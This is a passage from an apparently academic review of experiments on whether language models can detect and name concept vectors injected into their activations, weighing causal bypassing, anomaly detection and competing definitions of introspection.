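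In the third test, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the user's question, so the vector was absent while Qwen wrote its answer. Detection hardly changed. At some layers the difference was not significant, and at most others detection was only slightly higher with continued injection. But Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often, especially after injections at later layers. The researchers counted these mentions by exact match because the grader had sometimes been too lenient.

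Many of the correct names at those layers must therefore depend on the vector being active during the answer, as causal bypassing predicts. But while continued injection clearly increased mentions for injections at layers 50 to 90, it made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. These early layers matter more for the question of detection, because that is where Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in a fictional model. For injections at these layers, whatever allows Qwen to mention the concept is already in place when it starts to answer.

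That does not show that the early mentions are introspective, because the keys and values stored during the injection may keep making the word "bread" more likely after the experimenter removes the vector.

The fourth test measured how soon the model names a concept. Qwen often answered "yes" with its first token. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model defaults to "apple" early unless steering is strong enough to prevent it, and that steering takes time to override this default.

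The delay shows that the model usually does not have the correct name ready when it claims detection. The proposed explanation is less certain, because this test used layers 20 to 35, where stopping the injection early had made no significant difference to mentions. If continued steering gradually made the model mention the concept, stopping it should have reduced mentions at these layers too. A faint trace of the concept that takes many words to retrieve would fit both results, as would a steering effect that persists in the stored keys and values.

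Together, the four tests are good evidence that detection and naming rely on different processes in these models. They are weaker evidence that the detector receives no information about content, because none of them measures what it receives.

### Naming compared with steering alone

If steering alone produces the correct names, the same injection should also make the model name the concept when the question does not mention injected thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* tests this in several models that process images. The researchers injected a concept while showing the model a plain gray image, and asked either about injected thoughts or for "the first single word that comes to your mind".

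| Model | Reports an injection | Names the concept when asked about thoughts | Names it under steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Both naming columns require the exact word but are scored differently. When asked about thoughts, the model must report an injection as well as name the concept, and it must not name the concept as something in the image. Qwen3.5-4B reported an injection on only 2.7% of trials, so its score on that question could not exceed 2.7%, however easily it could name the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B reported most injections, so this limit does not explain its low score.

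Gemma-3-27B is the clear exception. It named the right concept in about 70% of the replies that reported an injection. Overall, it named the right concept nearly ten times as often as it did under steering alone. A general tendency to say the injected word can't explain this difference.

A tendency that depends on the question might still explain the result. The vector remained active during the answer, and the words "injected thought" could make the model more likely to output whatever the vector promotes. One baseline prompt is not enough to rule this out, as the two probabilities that Qwen3-235B gave to "apple" show. Several baseline prompts that ask for a word in different ways would give a better estimate of what steering can do.

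Gemma's naming is also easily disrupted. When a picture of an unrelated object replaced the gray image, detection at layer 37 fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. These rates also count close matches to the concept word. At layer 33, detection stayed at 45% with the object in view, but the model identified both the object and the injected concept in only 9% of trials. Even Gemma, the model with the strongest evidence for content access, can still detect injections when it mostly fails to name the concept.

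### Picking the concept from a list

*Latent Introspection* avoids the most direct form of causal bypassing. The vector is no longer active when the model reads the question, which gives a numbered list of nine concepts and "no injection", shuffled between trials. The model answers with a digit instead of the concept word, and a vector that promotes the word "love" should not directly promote whichever digit is assigned to "love" in that trial.

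The researchers measure how much the answer reveals about the injected concept as mutual information:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before we know which concept the researchers injected, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. With nine equally common concepts, I is 0 if the answers are unrelated to the injected concept and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if they are always right.

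When the prompt described the injection correctly but gave no background, the result was 0.61 bits. With the explanatory document about transformers, it was 1.05 bits. A model would achieve roughly the same result if it could always tell whether the concept belonged to a group of four or a group of five, but could not distinguish concepts within each group. The highest value for any of the 24 prompts was 1.66 bits.

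The average hides large differences between concepts. The table gives the results for the prompt with the document.

| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Average rate of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
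| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The average of the middle column is about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. "Programming" and "truth" make up three quarters of all answers, so their high scores are weaker evidence than they look. "Love" is better evidence, because the model chose it about eight times as often when "love" was injected as it did on average. Injecting "bread" did not make the model more likely to choose "bread".

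These figures come from applying the logit lens at layer 62 of the model's 64 layers, not from its final output. The researchers chose that layer because the information peaks around there and drops sharply in the last two layers. They also removed the probability that the model assigned to "no injection" and rescaled the rest. The result shows that information about the concept is present late in the network, even if the model would have answered "no injection".

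Some information about the vector's content must remain after the vector is removed. Random noise could not produce these results. A detector that registered only the size of the disturbance could do so only if the nine vectors differed consistently in how strongly they disturbed the model, and even then it would be hard to see why a stronger disturbance should point to "love".

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognizing them. A person who has just been reading about programming might pick "programming" from a list without noticing why. In the same way, the stored keys and values could make one item on the list stand out. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges this limit. A useful control would be to ask the model to choose its favorite item from the same list. If it chose the injected concept just as often, the answers would show that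 the content persists but not that the model treats it as injected.

The researchers also tested whether prompts that improve detection improve identification. Across the 24 prompts, detection and identification correlated at 0.68 in the 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests a shared ability. But mutual information was highest on a prompt where detection was at chance. In two larger models, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

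Llama 3.1 8B did much worse at choosing from a list. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Hahami and colleagues found that its accuracy was near chance on multiple-choice questions about the injected concept. The model had information about where an injection was made, but apparently little it could use to say what was injected. This result is only loosely comparable with *Latent Introspection*, because a test of final answers would miss information that is visible only at earlier layers. The March version of Hahami and colleagues' paper leaves out naming and cites causal bypassing as a reason.

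### Acting on an injected emotion

A model could also show that it has information about what was added by using that information in a task whose answer isn't about the concept. The researchers who taught five open-weight models a scale of low, medium and high strength designed two such tasks. In the first, the model adds two numbers but must double the result if it senses a particular emotion, such as anger. If the message is "17 + 25", the correct answer is 42 without an injection and 84 with an injection of anger. The model must ignore injections of other emotions.

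In the second task, the message contains the number of an amendment to the US Constitution. The model must summarize that amendment, or the next one if it senses the target emotion. For example, if the target emotion is anger and anger is injected when the message asks about the 12th Amendment, the model should summarize the 13th. The vector is active only while the model reads the message.

Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B did best at the arithmetic when given enough worked examples. The amendment task was harder, and only Gemma-4-31B's average over six emotions stayed clearly above the baseline. With anger as the target, Gemma-4-31B did well from the instructions alone and nearly solved the task with examples. In both tasks, it did much better with anger, joy, sadness and love than with fear and disgust.

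Simple causal bypassing cannot explain this success. An "anger" vector makes angry words more likely, but it doesn't directly tend to turn 42 into 84 or replace one amendment with the next. To answer correctly, the model has to combine the injected emotion with an instruction and then do a different calculation.

Gemma succeeded with four emotions, which suggests that it responded to their content. A detector that responded to certain directions regardless of content could do well with one emotion, such as anger, if it happened to respond to anger and not to the distractors. But when anger is the target, joy, sadness and love are among the distractors, so a model that reacted to all four in the same way would double the sum or skip an amendment on many distractor trials. Separate results for trials with the target, with a distractor and with no injection would confirm that Gemma told the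 emotions apart.

Size is an equally poor explanation. Gemma did well on the amendments before seeing any examples, when it could not yet have learned to match vector lengths to answers. With examples, a model might learn such a rule, for instance that the longest vector means "double", because vectors for different emotions could have different lengths here.

However, the model does not have to detect an injection to follow the instruction. A message that contains only "17 + 25" has no emotional tone, but the vector may cause later layers to process it as if it were angry. The model could then follow the instruction just as it would follow a rule to double the sum whenever the user sounded angry. It would be using what the vector represents without detecting that anyone had added it.

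The gated tasks are the clearest evidence that the content of what was added can guide a response other than by making the concept's own word more likely. So far, it comes mainly from one or two models and six emotions. Emotions may also be easier for models to use than other concepts, since models routinely adjust their replies to a user's mood.

### Where naming works best, and what training adds

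If models named concepts correctly because the injected vector steered them toward the concept's word, naming should be easier with later injections, since fewer layers would remain to weaken or transform that push. When Macar and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B complete replies that already claimed detection, its naming accuracy did rise as they moved the injection toward the last layers, while detection peaked at middle layers. Concepts that were easier to detect were also easier to name, but only when the injection was at the middle layers or later.

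In Qwen3-235B, detection likewise peaked at layer 30 and correct naming at layer 70. But in Llama 3.1 405B, both peaked at layer 30, so the separation by depth is not universal. Different peaks don't prove that the mechanisms are entirely separate, because a shared early step followed by different later steps could also produce them.

Training affects detection and naming differently. The permanent vector that Macar and colleagues trained for Gemma raised detection across a broad range of layers but improved naming only within a narrower band. At its best position, it added 21.9 percentage points to naming in completed replies, less than a third of its gain in detection. Training on detection alone did little for naming in the small model trained by Thompson and colleagues, but the model reached 84% accuracy when its training included names, so the information needed for naming was available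 to it.

Training can also introduce causal bypassing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report properties of their own activations, such as the activity of a neuron. After ordinary training on correct answers, the reports did not properly follow the activation when the experimenters altered it. Including such alterations in the training removed most of the problem without reducing accuracy on unaltered activations. High accuracy after ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that a model's reports depend on the activations they describe.

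### The part of a vector that can be put into words

Concept vectors encode much more than a tendency to produce one word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, split each vector into a part that the model can readily put into words and a remainder.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ affects what the model may say now or later. They averaged this effect over many token positions and a thousand prompts:

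J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output step gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "lightning" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to say "lightning" at some point. Averaging matters because a direction might produce the word in one unusual context but not in others.

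The researchers computed concept vectors by Lindsey's method and approximated each one with a combination of 16 of these word directions. This combination, the verbalizable part, accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then had to name it. The researchers swapped the representation of the chosen item for that of another, for example rugby for soccer, at every token. Swapping the pure word directions brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials. The rate was 59% with the verbalizable parts of the concept vectors and 5% with the remainders, rescaled to the same size.

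The researchers then repeated the injected-thought test, adding vectors only during the user's turn and starting the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. The verbalizable part led the model to name the injected concept nearly as often as the pure word direction did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. When they kept later layers from rebuilding the verbalizable part, the remainder had almost no effect.

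The length of the added vector does not determine whether a model can name the concept. A direction can be strongly associated with a concept and make up most of its vector, yet barely help the model name it. Two vectors of equal length may therefore differ greatly in how much of that length helps with naming, which may be why naming rates vary so much between concepts and between ways of making vectors.

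The method partly guarantees this result, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the word directions for their effect on the model's words. But injecting "lightning" during the user's turn made the model say "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, not earlier. Causal bypassing remains possible in a weaker form, in which the vector primes the model to say "lightning" at the first place in a sentence where the word fits.

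Without an injection, Sonnet 4.5 most often completed the claim with "elephant". The Jacobian lens showed "elephant" among the model's verbalizable content while it was still processing the question, at the comma after "If so". The researchers therefore suspected that the model takes its answer partly from such content at earlier tokens. A made-up answer may thus have the same source as a correct one, and an injection may succeed by displacing the default "elephant". It is unclear whether Qwen's "apple" answers arise this way. Lederman and Mahowald found almost no sign of "apple" in Qwen's layers before an injection, but they used the logit lens, which is less reliable at early layers.

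Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply for it with a claim of detection, so their test does not show which part of a concept vector makes a model say "yes". Injecting the verbalizable part and the remainder separately, at equal length, and asking Lindsey's original question would show this. If the remainder triggered detection about as often as the verbalizable part, the model would be detecting something it can barely put into words. If only the verbalizable part triggered detection, detection and naming would have more in common than Lederman and Mahowald's tests suggest.

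## Whether sensing a disturbance counts as introspection

A model that can rank two injections by strength, without knowing what either one represents, has some information about its own state. Researchers disagree about whether reporting that information is introspection, partly because they have different views on what happens inside the model and partly on how strictly to define introspection.

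### Four criteria applied to a report of strength

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Llama 3.1 8B is a useful test case because, at its best setting, it correctly picked which of two sentences had the stronger injection 83% of the time, but it apparently had little usable information about what the vectors represented.

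Accuracy means the description is correct. If the model says the second sentence received the stronger injection, and it did, the report is accurate even if the model can't name the concept. If the model also wrongly says the thought was about apples, its claim about strength is still true. Lindsey's definition allows for partly correct reports like this, because a model can be aware of some components of its state and not others.

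A description is grounded if it depends causally on the aspect it describes, so that changing this aspect would change the description. When Hahami and colleagues swapped the two strengths without changing the text, the model's answers tended to change accordingly. But the answers may depend on something that is only correlated with strength. For example, a model that responds only to a vector's component along a few directions will rank two "bread" injections correctly, because that component grows with strength, but it may not detect a random vector of the same length. Its report would then be only loosely grounded in strength.

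Internality requires that a model's internal state influence its report without passing through the model's own output. A model would fail this test if it wrote three garbled sentences and inferred from them that the injection was strong. The Llama comparison passes because the researchers took the answer from the logits before the model had written anything.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test. The model must register a fact about its own state, not just translate the state into words. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love", so the sentence is true even though the model recognized nothing beforehand. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because stimulation that makes it say "love" doesn't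 directly make it say "yes".

Lindsey adds that the model may recognize only one property of the thought, such as that it was unusual in the context. A report can therefore count as introspective even if the model doesn't know what the thought was about. But he says that his experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. The strength comparison gives even weaker evidence, because a heavily disturbed sentence may simply attract more attention, and the model may output the number of whichever sentence attracts the most, which would be close to a direct translation.

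### The argument for anomaly detection

Singh and colleagues use a stronger notion of introspection, which requires a dedicated capacity, in addition to ordinary processing, to inspect one's own hidden states. They set aside a weaker notion, in which a system learns about itself through the same inferences it would use to learn about others, because they consider it too easy to satisfy. Their argument has five steps.

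1. Introspection in the strong sense is a second-order process, meaning a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system.
2. A test of introspection must ask about something that the input does not reveal. If t is the text, h(t) the hidden states and y the correct answer, the mutual information I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) should be high.
3. Lindsey's test meets this condition by design, since the text is the same with and without an injection. The condition is not sufficient, however, because a language model computes everything from its hidden states. A model that classifies a film review as positive also reads its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection.
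4. A first-order process that reacts to anything irregular would also produce "yes" on injection trials and "no" on control trials.
5. Success on the test therefore cannot establish introspection. That requires evidence from inside the model of a second-order process that is separable from first-order processing.

A second-order process might have its own circuits and its own kinds of failure. A failure in first-order processing makes the answer wrong, whereas a second-order failure may leave the answer right but the confidence in it misplaced. Singh and colleagues regard the circuit that Macar and colleagues traced in Gemma-3-27B as a first step, but they point out that it could belong to a first-order anomaly detector.

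The third step is hard to dispute, and it applies both to reports of strength and to a plain "yes". The first step is a choice of definition, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

### Injected thoughts and obsessive prompts

If models detect irregularities in general, they should also react to irregular text. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt contained sentences such as "You are obsessed with X." They first gave the models only two answers to choose from, an injected thought or nothing. The table shows how often two of the models claimed there was an injected thought.

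| What the researchers did | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Injected a concept vector | 35.8% | 10.9% |
| Added obsessive text | 32.9% | 48.5% |

Gemma claimed that a thought had been injected more than four times as often after obsessive text as after a real injection. Qwen2.5-72B almost never claimed this in any condition.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because neither of the available answers was correct for the obsessive text. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about volcanoes could reasonably say that someone put a thought in its mind. The researchers therefore ran a second version with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. Llama 3.1 70B gave the following results with one of the two prompts they tried.

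| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model often detected that an injection had changed something, but it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. There is slight evidence that it could tell the two apart. When it reported any manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after obsessive text. However, the rates varied widely between concepts, and the smaller Llama model showed hardly any difference.

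The bottom row suggests that the models also had trouble with the task itself. Identifying the obsessive sentences required only reading visible text, yet Llama 3.1 70B answered "nothing" more than half the time. A model that can't reliably classify visible text in this format may fail to classify injections for the same reason.

The depth of the injections may also have contributed. In the main experiments, the best settings for the Llama models were at layers 2 and 4, where adding a vector may act much like changing the words. Singh and colleagues also tried later layers, but for these models they added vectors of length 8 or less at every depth, so the later injections were probably weak relative to the activations.

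In a different test of whether models can tell thoughts from text, Lindsey injected a concept vector at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All nine production Claude models performed well above chance on both tasks. The injection evidently did not overwrite the text, but the vector could have steered the model toward the right word, so the result doesn't show that the models recognized where the word came from.

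Singh and colleagues also examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that didn't ask about injections. A model reads a false statement, for example that someone who worked in Paris worked in London. The experimenters measure how prominent each city is in the model's hidden states, sort the results into three levels, and ask the model to predict the level from 30 labeled examples. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored between 39% and 47%, where chance is 33%. Simple classifiers that received only the input embeddings of two of the names scored between 48% and 54%. The classifiers had more examples to learn from, so the comparison isn't fair, but their scores show that the names alone contain enough information for the task. The task therefore fails the condition in the second step of the argument.

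### Anomaly detection as a first stage

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it. Using Lindsey's criteria, they count a model as introspecting when it detects an internal change and its report depends on that change, does not come from reading the model's own output, and does more than convert the change directly into an answer.

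For the last condition, they rely on their gating experiment. When the models' router heads carried the position of an injection but their gate heads did not signal one, the models still mostly answered "none". Also, in the middle layers, before the position was clearly readable, the models' activations already differed between trials that would end in "none" and trials that would end in a position.

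This is good evidence against a direct mapping from the perturbation to a position label. It is weaker evidence that the model represents its own state, because ordinary tasks may involve the same two stages. To find a misspelled word among ten, for example, a model might also use some heads to detect whether there is one and others to locate it.

The three models failed to report long random vectors, which is evidence against a detector that responds to every irregularity. The first-order explanation could still hold if the detector responds only to concepts that are out of place. Zou and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced one of the ten words, but it is only weak evidence against this narrower detector.

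### People who invent reasons

Lederman and Mahowald defend content-free detection as a form of introspection by comparing it with human self-reports. They cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own behavior using general beliefs about what usually causes what, and when they are right, it is because those beliefs happen to fit. As evidence, they note that outsiders who only hear a description of the situation tend to give the same explanations.

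In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly all of the shoppers denied it.

Lederman and Mahowald see the same pattern in their models, which detect a real signal that something unusual happened and then invent an account of what it was. Qwen's "apple" guesses do resemble the shoppers' reasons, since both are plausible default answers. The comparison fits less well for detection. The shoppers knew that they preferred one pair but did not sense that anything had influenced them, whereas Qwen reports an influence it can't identify. The stockings experiment supports the claim that people invent explanations, but it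 doesn't show people detecting an influence without knowing what it was.

### A thermometer and a drugged coffee

Suppose engineers give a model a component that computes the length of the residual stream and prints it. The reports are accurate, grounded and internal, but they fail Lindsey's fourth criterion because the component converts the state directly into a number, as a thermometer does with temperature.

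The wording of Singh and colleagues' first step excludes this device less clearly. The component's input is the result of the model's other computations, but so is the input of every layer, and they do not want to count all layers as introspecting. A second-order process must therefore do more than take activations as its input. One candidate definition, by Kammerer and Frankish and quoted by Lindsey, requires a system to represent its own mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behavior. A number would not qualify if the model only printed it, but might if it made the model recheck its arithmetic. Detection doesn't guarantee this kind of control. Zou and colleagues note that in *Steering Awareness*, the ability to detect steering did not go together with the ability to resist it.

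Suppose someone slips a sedative into a woman's coffee. She feels that something is wrong with her and getting worse, but she has no idea what it is. Most people would call this introspection, so a model's ignorance of the cause or nature of a disturbance doesn't rule introspection out. But her feeling counts as introspection only because she attributes the strangeness to herself. If she felt the same way whenever someone rearranged her furniture, and couldn't tell the two situations apart, we could learn little from her report about her own state in particular. Llama 3.1 8B was in roughly this position in the test with two answers.

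Lindsey also asked Claude Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that injections were possible. With an injection, the rate of "yes" rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. This looks as if the model sensed something unusual without identifying it. The injection could also have just made "yes" a more likely answer, since a rise from 20% to 42% takes a shift of only about 1.1 logits.

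### What depends on the definition

Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this too permissive. They require a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models that reasoned about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, could appear to introspect under the permissive definition but fail the stricter one.

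| Definition | Does a correct report of strength, without content, qualify? |
|---|---|
| Comsa and Shanahan | Yes, if the strength of the injection helped cause the report. |
| Lindsey | Yes, if the model also registers its state and does not just translate it into an answer. |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, compared with someone who sees only the text. Probably not, compared with someone who can measure the activations. |
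| Singh and colleagues | Only with evidence of a separable second-order process. |

Two researchers could agree on every fact about a model and still choose different answers from this table. More experiments would not resolve that part of the dispute.

To test whether models use the same components to detect injections and odd text, researchers could ask a model to find an out-of-place word among ten, while setting the gate heads that Zou and colleagues identified to their outputs from a run with no out-of-place word. If the model then stopped reporting the word, the heads would be part of a general anomaly detector. If it still found the word but could no longer report injections, the heads would be better candidates for a separate process that detects injections.

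A fairer three-answer test would first confirm that the model can recognize obsessive text in that format. The experimenters would then inject vectors at several depths, scaling each vector's length to the activations at that depth.

Researchers could also test whether a model uses what it senses by injecting vectors of different strengths during arithmetic problems and asking how confident the model is in each answer. If its reported confidence fell as the strength rose, even on problems it solved correctly, it might be taking the disturbance into account. But an injection can also lower reported confidence by making the model less certain of its answer, so researchers would need to compare these trials with ones in which confusing text made it equally uncertain.
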